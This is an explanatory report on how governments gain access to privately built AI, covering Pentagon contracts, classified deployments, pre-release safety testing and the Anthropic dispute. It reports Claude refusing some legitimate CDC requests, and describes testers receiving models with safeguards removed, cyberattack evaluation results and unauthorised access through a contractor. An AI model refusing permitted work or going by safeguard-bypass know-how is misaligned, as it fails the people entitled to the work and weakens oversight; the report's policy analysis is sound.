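# How governments gain access to privately built AI, and what it means for safety

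## What counts as state access to a company's AI?

State access to a company's AI takes several forms. Governments buy subscriptions, test models before public release, demand records about users, run models on secret military networks, and sometimes threaten companies that refuse them. These forms differ in how much control passes from the company to the state and in whether outsiders can find out about them.

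The question arises now because companies, not states, build the strongest AI systems. CDAO (2025), the AI office of the US Department of Defense, wrote that frontier AI companies "lead development of the most advanced AI models" when it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. (The department, or the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) An army that wants the strongest AI has to get it from a supplier, which may have its own rules.

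### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or, with access to other tools, carry out tasks for a user. A trained model consists of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, or alter it by training it further, without asking its maker. Companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers send requests over a network. Some developers instead publish the weights of a model, known as an open-weight model, and cannot control who runs it.

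Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, has three layers of protection, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. First, Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests. Second, software around the model monitors activity in real time and sometimes intervenes. Third, the contract includes a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model.

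Refusals, filters and monitoring are technical safeguards that work whether or not the customer agrees to them. A usage policy relies on the customer's promise to follow it. The company can't respond to a violation until it finds out, and on a secret network it may have no way to do so.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for testing and containing severe risks from their models, such as help with building biological weapons. These frameworks cover the company's own conduct, such as what it will check before a release. They don't give the company any control over a customer who already has the model.

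### From reading a report to giving orders

The weakest form of access, in terms of control over the AI, is information. The state receives test results from the company, or records of what users typed, without getting access to the model itself. In the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, for example, all four companies agreed to brief the department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, as The Intercept reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) after suing for the papers. The company assembles such material itself, so it knows what it has handed over, and it can contest a demand that it thinks is unlawful. Still, this form of access may matter most to a person whose conversations the police are reading.

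Ordinary use of the commercial product gives the state somewhat more access. In September 2026, OpenAI and the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal that waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for federal, state, local and tribal governments (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). An official with such an account can do roughly what any office worker can. The company's filters still apply, and the company can close the account.

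Those safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, presumably because a question about a dangerous pathogen looks much the same whoever asks it. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to open the model up for the agency's mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

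A government may also get a model before the public does. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers can't learn whether a model could help carry out an attack if it refuses to discuss one. Officials therefore handle a more permissive version than ordinary customers get. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards.

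Government testing of a model can gradually turn into government use. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work, before making it available outside the company. It later gave government partners access, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, deployed the model soon afterwards, according to news reports in the court record. A company can still refuse access at this stage. Anthropic did so in September 2026, when it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

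A government-tuned model is a version that the company trains or configures for state users, usually so that it refuses fewer requests. The best-documented example is Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's technical influence therefore comes almost entirely from how it trains the model before delivery.

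A government that has a copy of the weights on its own network can run the model without any connection to the company that made it. The company can't see the prompts or shut the model down. If the government also has engineers and direct access to the weights, it can train the model to stop refusing requests. But a government may be able to use a model without being able to alter it, since a contractor may host the weights and let officials do nothing but send prompts. Anthropic's role in the Pentagon's use of Claude ends when it provides the model to the department or a prime contractor. After that, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model, though there is no proof that officials could retrain it.

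Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, free of any vendor's policy. This is an opinion essay, not a study of a deployment, but the argument seems right for the model the government already has. It is weaker for that model's replacement. Anthropic, for example, cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. A state without a frontier laboratory must go back to a company for the replacement or settle for whatever open-weight models are available.

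Where a model runs can matter more than how its maker tuned it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that stays in the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. If the company's account of its own deal is accurate, OpenAI can notice and block far more on a classified network than Anthropic could with Claude Gov.

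The strongest form is the power to order a company to drop a restriction, hold back a release or cut off a customer. Such an order could reach every copy of a model and every later version, whereas a copy of the weights gives the state only one model. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to get Claude without the usage restrictions. The rules for such interventions are far from clear even to legislators. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration to ask what public process and standards it uses when deciding to restrict a frontier model's development, release, export or continued deployment. A company that receives an order at least knows about it, but its main way to stop the order is to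 go to court.

### When access is informal

Access can be informal because no statute sets its terms, because the public cannot read them, or because the company consented under threat. An arrangement may be informal in one of these ways but not the others, so specifying which applies is more useful than debating whether it counts as informal.

"Statute" and "threat" both need narrower definitions. If a statute allows an agency to sign contracts but leaves open what the AI may do, the parties set the terms rather than the legislature. A threat has to be more than the prospect of losing the sale, since any buyer may decline to buy, and the court in Anthropic's case accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendor. A government goes further when it threatens a company's business with everyone else, or takes by compulsion what the company will not sell.

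Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would either invoke the Defense Production Act or designate the company a supply-chain risk (a supplier found to endanger government systems) and bar the department's partners from working with it. Anthropic refused, so there was no consent to judge. If it had signed, the access would have been informal even if the whole contract had been public.

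The reseller Carahsoft has publicly posted the Enterprise Agreement that OpenAI offers to agencies buying through the GSA Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated government contracts. Nothing about the agreement suggests a threat. Federal procurement rules govern the purchase, but the agreement also incorporates OpenAI's own policies, so the company, not Congress, writes many of the limits on use. A strict reading of the statute test would make even this routine purchase partly informal, along with nearly every other way governments buy AI, so secrecy and threats are better criteria for separating the cases.

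The GSA has been trying to write its own standard terms. In June 2026 it asked for comments on a draft clause for language models, so contractors could object to the wording before it took effect. Because the draft was public, the law firm Crowell & Moring could also tell its clients, in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), how it differed from an earlier draft, including on a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose".

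The Pentagon's agreements with the AI companies are much harder to read. They are Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside standard federal purchasing rules and, as Poulson explains, are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website. The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks.

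Because of redactions, outside readers can't check whether OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon contains a disputed phrase. The Intercept reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the released papers defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document with the definition was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon now agrees with OpenAI. They may well be right, but the text under the same heading in the February contract is redacted.

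OpenAI has published some clauses of its agreement with the Pentagon. One allows use "for all lawful purposes", which makes it an "any lawful use" term, and others restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Readers cannot tell how the unpublished sections qualify these clauses. No threat against OpenAI is on record, but it signed on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and seeing the government punish a rival may be enough to pressure a supplier into agreeing.

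The American voluntary testing agreement is more secret than a military contract, although it sounds milder. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other "trusted partners" received it, and could select those partners together with officials. A classified benchmarking process determines which models the framework covers. Congress did not set these terms, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

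The finished framework is not public. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for it in September 2026, and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complained on the group's behalf that the White House had not disclosed the contents, the participating companies or the legal basis. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reviews the list of records, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. People briefed at the White House told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities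 and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state of the art".

Voluntary deals can be public. The UK government published on its website the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, which covers public services and joint research.

It is harder to judge whether companies join the American framework freely. Allen argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get them, and points to its past retaliation against AI companies. The government's list of withheld records gives this some support, because 28 of the 30 records are messages to AI labs that identify partners cleared for early access to a model. The list shows that officials took part in choosing a company's first customers, but not whether any lab wanted different ones or what would have happened to a lab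 that insisted.

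## How do governments acquire AI systems by agreement?

Governments usually get access to commercial AI by signing a contract, often with a company that did not build the model. For example, Claude became available on secret US government networks through Amazon and Palantir about eight months before Anthropic, which built it, had an agreement with the Pentagon's own AI office.

### From the laboratory to a classified network

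Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was the first intermediary. Anthropic trained Claude and offered it to government customers on AWS servers, including through a marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. Agencies that got Claude this way also accepted Anthropic's usage policy, with some changes. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as spotting a covert sabotage campaign. At that stage, the bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remained in place. The exceptions applied only to models in a fairly low risk tier of Anthropic's safety framework.

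Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, was the second. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that officials could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform to search large collections of documents and look for patterns. Claude ran on an Amazon hosting service, in an environment for which Palantir had obtained accreditation at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud-security level for secret information. Few companies hold that accreditation. A laboratory that wants its model on a secret network can work through one of them instead of getting accredited itself.

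So an analyst who put a question to Claude was using a Palantir product on Amazon's infrastructure, and the analyst's employer had its contract with Palantir. Anthropic's limits came in one level up. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as one "to which DoW platform partners agreed". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, similarly placed the terms in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". (A prime contractor signs with the government directly and may bring in other companies as subcontractors.)

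Anthropic's own complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, goes further and alleges that the department itself "had previously agreed to those same conditions". If only Anthropic's partner, Palantir, had agreed to them, a Pentagon office that ignored the policy would break no promise to Anthropic. Anthropic would presumably have to raise the matter with Palantir, which would then have to confront its own customer.

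The Pentagon's security agency also vetted Anthropic itself for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the cloud providers and the department test it. The court found that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

Buying through an integrator appeals to the government partly because it can replace the model and keep the software around it. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine battlefield data and find targets, had moved "months ago". But Michael has an interest in making the change sound easy. In February an unnamed Pentagon source had predicted that it would be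 "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". In March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and it was still finishing after the deadline.

Claude can also contribute to a military system without Anthropic being part of the contract. A defence contractor may use Claude under an ordinary commercial licence to write code, then sell that code to the Pentagon. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the court that the supply-chain-risk designation would not stop this, even for a national security system, and would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a specific piece of work.

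### Prototype agreements

In 2025 the Pentagon began contracting directly with AI laboratories. OpenAI received its award in June, and on 14 July the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to all four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement" and said it would build working prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data.

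The Federal Acquisition Regulation prescribes much of the contract for ordinary federal purchases, including standard clauses and accounting requirements. Congress lets the Pentagon set aside most of these rules and negotiate the terms when it buys a prototype through an "other transaction agreement." If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the work succeeds, it can then give the same company a production contract without a new competition. A company that wins a prototype agreement may therefore earn much more than the prototype payment.

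The main argument for these agreements is that they bring in companies that would otherwise avoid defence work. Several administrations have tried to persuade technology firms to bid, with mixed results, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Paperwork was one obstacle, and another was that staff at some of the big Silicon Valley companies objected to the work after their managers had won it. A prototype agreement reduces the paperwork but does not address those objections. For example, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a database entry for OpenAI's award, lists it as exempt from federal cost accounting standards and free of the usual subcontracting plan.

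The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon may spend on the award, and the same entry suggests that it had committed only about a hundredth of that to OpenAI by the end of March 2026. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 when it made the award. The entry still showed about $2 million at the end of March, and an amendment had raised the potential value by one dollar. The database may be missing money for the later classified work, so the true total could be higher.

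A much less well-known deal came with more money up front. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and committed the full $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. Poulson describes it as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, and found that readers need an account with a government login service to see the official disclosure.

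It's unclear how closely the Pentagon examined the four companies' models before choosing them. DefenseScoop asked whether and how the AI office had vetted them for safe military use, and did not get a full answer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the Pentagon always has the data it would need, because suppliers treat so much about their systems as proprietary. It also says the department has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems. The tests of Claude in the court record are some reassurance, but they took place before deployment and don't show how the department picked its suppliers.

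### What the released contracts show

The best evidence on the four agreements comes from documents that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the original 2025 deals and later amendments, and describe arrangements closer to a joint research programme than a software purchase.

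The Pentagon and the companies share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets built for its own uses, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief officials on their models and give feedback on the department's AI strategy. Google is also to report on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified sessions, and to run seminars on "responsible AI". Staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

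One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so the department expected to influence the models as well as use them. A laboratory that knows which tasks its military customer cares about, and has that customer's test data, can train its models for those tasks. It is not clear from the released text whether any of the four did so, or whether it affected the models that ordinary customers use.

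Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The clauses on shared briefings and exercises support her claim that they worked closely together. It is harder to establish from these papers that the work was on such systems, because the Pentagon blacked out the descriptions of what the companies were to deliver under later versions of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

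The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that this is a conflict of interest. She says laboratories have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have focused on risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She prefers independent assessment. Laboratories' forecasts are still worth having, because a laboratory knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders cannot. But the Pentagon may treat them as a substitute for its own testing, which would be dangerous.

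OpenAI's amended contract for classified networks lets the company place engineers inside the military to help officials install and use its models. They can be posted to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. An engineer there might see far more of how a model is used than Anthropic could through Palantir. But the visible text gives these engineers a support role, and any power to object or to report back to the company would probably be in the blacked-out section on oversight.

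The documents on Google and xAI contain no oversight section. When The Intercept published its account in September 2026, the government had released a classified-network contract only for OpenAI and still owed the equivalent papers for the other companies. Google and xAI may have asked for less, but the comparison won't be fair until those papers are released.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

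When CDAO announced the four prototype agreements, it listed several other ways military staff could already use commercial models. Senior headquarters staff could use an Army workspace run by the company Ask Sage, and other staff could use models built into the department's data platforms, including Maven.

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in late 2025, offers commercial models on one website for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026) gives the site's user count as 3 million civilian and military personnel. That is roughly the department's whole workforce, so the figure probably counts everyone allowed to log in, rather than active users. The Pentagon first asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" during talks in autumn 2025 about adding its models to the site.

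Much of the work on such a platform is likely to be office work. The Army has used generative AI to draft official purchasing documents (Breaking Defense, 2025). Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent at a conference in September 2026 disagreed about how useful GenAI.mil was. One would not accept a document from staff unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude privately and estimated that 20 minutes with it at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. This official also complained of being unable to build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In July, however, a GenAI.mil team had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them, so access to the platform evidently varies.

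The Pentagon now has direct agreements for classified networks with companies at every level of the supply chain. DW reported that it signed with seven companies in May 2026: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chip maker Nvidia, SpaceX (which had taken over xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that builds open-source models. Oracle also signed, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals*. The official announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, which is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it until the contracts are public.

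Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whichever company supplied it, because the leading model changes from month to month. He is surely right. Having several suppliers also weakens each of them in a negotiation, because a company that insists on a restriction now has rivals installed on the same networks.

### Civilian agencies and the GSA's draft clause

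Civilian agencies mostly buy through the US General Services Administration, which negotiates once for many offices. In August 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to make Claude available to all three branches of the federal government. Some institutions make their own arrangements. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, whose research includes nuclear deterrence, was to give more than 10,000 staff access to Claude.

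Central purchasing makes it easy for agencies to start or stop using a model. On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, the GSA ended that agreement and removed Claude from USAi, its shared AI service for agencies. An internal State Department message told staff to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor), so the order also affected purchases made through other sellers.

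A week later the GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that contracting officers would have had to put into every contract for AI capabilities. The clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have overridden any other terms on AI in the contract, including the seller's commercial licence, as the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *AI for Government* (2026). A company's usage policy would not have applied wherever it conflicted with the clause. Contractors had seven days to comment.

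The GSA published a much-revised version in June that concentrates on protecting government data that a language model processes. Crowell & Moring list the move away from the broad licence among the new protections for contractors, along with safeguards for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before the government terminates the contract. This suggests the GSA dropped the licence or at least narrowed it.

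The June draft's requirements would still apply to developers, operators and integrators that may have no contract with the government themselves, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The GSA's rules would pass from the agency through the seller to the developer, the opposite direction from Anthropic's usage policy, which passed from Anthropic through Palantir towards the Pentagon. A developer that wanted federal customers would have to accept the rules even if a reseller did all the selling. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when the law firm Jenner & Block published Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

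### A French agreement, and models that need none

France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, that gives the armed forces access to the company's models on infrastructure in France. The ministry therefore doesn't have to rely on a foreign supplier or cloud. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could keep running those if the relationship broke down. An American-style dispute over permitted uses could still arise, because Mistral is a private company with its own terms.

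A military doesn't need an agreement to use an open-weight model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence that for a long time prohibited military use. In 2024 researchers at institutions tied to China's People's Liberation Army nonetheless published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they had made by further training an early Llama model. Meta could object that this broke its licence, but it couldn't cut off access, because downloaded weights can be run without Meta's servers.

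Meta opened Llama to American defence and intelligence work later that year, but the models still reached the government mostly through contractors. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* names Palantir, Lockheed Martin, Amazon and Booz Allen among the partners Meta needed to handle security and procurement requirements. Another partner, Scale AI, trained Llama 3 further to produce Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weak points. Anyone may download the weights, but a soldier on a secret network still needs someone to install the model on approved computers and keep it running. Intermediaries sell that service for both open and closed models. By releasing the weights, Meta gives up the ability to withdraw the model or to insist on being asked before someone retrains it for war.

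## What do governments gain through safety testing and early access?

A government that tests a model before release gets to use a system that the public and its foreign rivals don't have, often in a version with the refusals removed. An intelligence agency might want that version for its own operations, and in the United States the NSA now helps run the testing.

### What the testers receive

The US government announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI, the US testing centre, has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The agreements cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. Officials from across government may take part, and national-security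 experts from several agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes. Some of the work can happen in classified settings.

NIST's announcement of the agreements does not specify how long officials may keep a model with reduced safeguards or whether they may use it for anything besides testing. It also does not indicate that companies hand over the weights, so a company can presumably cut off access when the test ends.

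Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It depends on the companies' consent, so Anthropic could turn it down in September 2026. Earlier that year, the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Mythos could complete the attack with some reliability. It treats the result as outside confirmation of Anthropic's warnings, which some people had dismissed as publicity.

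In July 2026 the British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with leading closed models, whose weights their makers keep private. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measured how often a model could exploit one to run any program on the victim's machine. Another was a 32-step network attack like the one set for Mythos.

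| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Network attacks finished | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The figures therefore describe what a model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, such as a skilled criminal, or for someone whose supplier had agreed to remove them, such as a government.

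### What the public gets to see

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports this, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. By November CAISI had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

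The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, during this supposed silence. It may have been an exception because its main subject was Chinese. *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Budd, praises the centre for showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones, and that kind of report suits a government that wants American companies to win. One report doesn't establish a policy, but if the centre publishes only on foreign models, Americans won't learn from its reports about the models they use most.

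Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a report that describes exactly how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. But testers can publish a score without publishing the method. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, did this in March 2026. It reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it, and that a full attempt cost about £65. A civilian testing centre could publish similar results, given that a branch of an intelligence agency already has.

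### The NSA's place in American testing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shifted American testing towards the security agencies. Under the order, the director of the NSA must consult several other officials and then decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, design the rules for early access. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role.

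The civilian agencies are poorly equipped to act as a counterweight. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, according to TechNews in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026).

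The centre has also moved closer to the White House. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably because Trump had decided in September that the government should call AI "Super Intelligence". In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which also reported that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited those two advisers to help manage the centre. By November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

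The order told agencies to design the access framework "with AI developers". But according to people familiar with the plans, cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details on the morning of the August briefing where officials presented it. The companies had apparently done little of the designing. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, in which case it may have held few surprises for them.

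Only participating companies can read the finished rules. One open question in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) is whether a foreign government can be a "trusted partner" with early access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the possibility that the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. That would be a serious problem for the British institute, whose work depends on American companies being free to share their models with it.

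### Can a company decline?

Ball and Frazier argued in May that the president probably cannot force companies to submit models for vetting. They found the Defense Production Act a poor fit, for example, because it doesn't clearly provide for making a company hand over a model. They preferred a voluntary two- to three-week test before general release. CAISI would run the test and tell CISA if it found a serious cyber threat. CISA might then be able to use an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and businesses protect themselves. Companies would have a reason to cooperate, since few would want to be blamed for an attack that a test could have predicted.

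The order signed four weeks later is also voluntary on paper. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models, which meant the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that other companies will now treat such requests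 as orders. The Center often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the political right.

OpenAI's case partly supports them, because the government was able to delay a major product without invoking any law. But the delay was short, and the case doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls, so a company deciding whether to submit its next model for testing has to consider that doing so could give the department evidence for restricting it.

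### From testing Mythos to using it

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. The federal government got access after negotiations with the White House.

Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model. At the time, the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Reuters could not immediately verify the account (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Other reports have named NASA, a civilian agency, as a user. These reports don't establish whether the NSA was looking for flaws in its own networks or in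 someone else's.

That distinction matters because the NSA both protects the government's most sensitive systems and breaks into foreign ones. When it discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. Since 2017 the White House has had a published procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the arguments and the NSA acts as secretariat. With a model that finds flaws far faster than people can, the government will have to make this choice much more often.

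Early access is also meant to support defense. The executive order directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, with the NSA among its advisers. The order does not require the NSA to give the clearinghouse every flaw it finds.

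Early access also creates a security risk, because each new group of users is another route by which a restricted model can leak. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through a third-party contractor, but it is an automated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence on the details.

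### How separate are testers and users?

The NSA director's power to decide which models are covered is the clearest example of the conflict of interest in American testing. Only covered models come with the 30-day head start, so an agency that wants to use a powerful hacking model has a reason to classify it as covered. It may also have a reason to prefer a slow release, because foreign targets can't use the model to repair their systems before they get it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on either motive, and a fast release to defenders would benefit the American networks it protects. But the tests and rules are secret, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it had acted on them.

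The law does little to separate the two roles. Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into statute, as Transformer notes in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so an administration can reassign them. The executive order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model it gets early, but leaves their content to the unpublished framework. Those limits could be strict, or they could let the NSA use the model for operations during the 30 days.

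Budgets separate the roles somewhat better, because CAISI gets its money through the Commerce Department and the NSA through the Pentagon. But CAISI is less independent than it seems, since it is small, has little money, and has to borrow experts from the agencies that have them. Otherwise the separation depends on what the agencies do in practice, which changed several times in 2026 without any new law.

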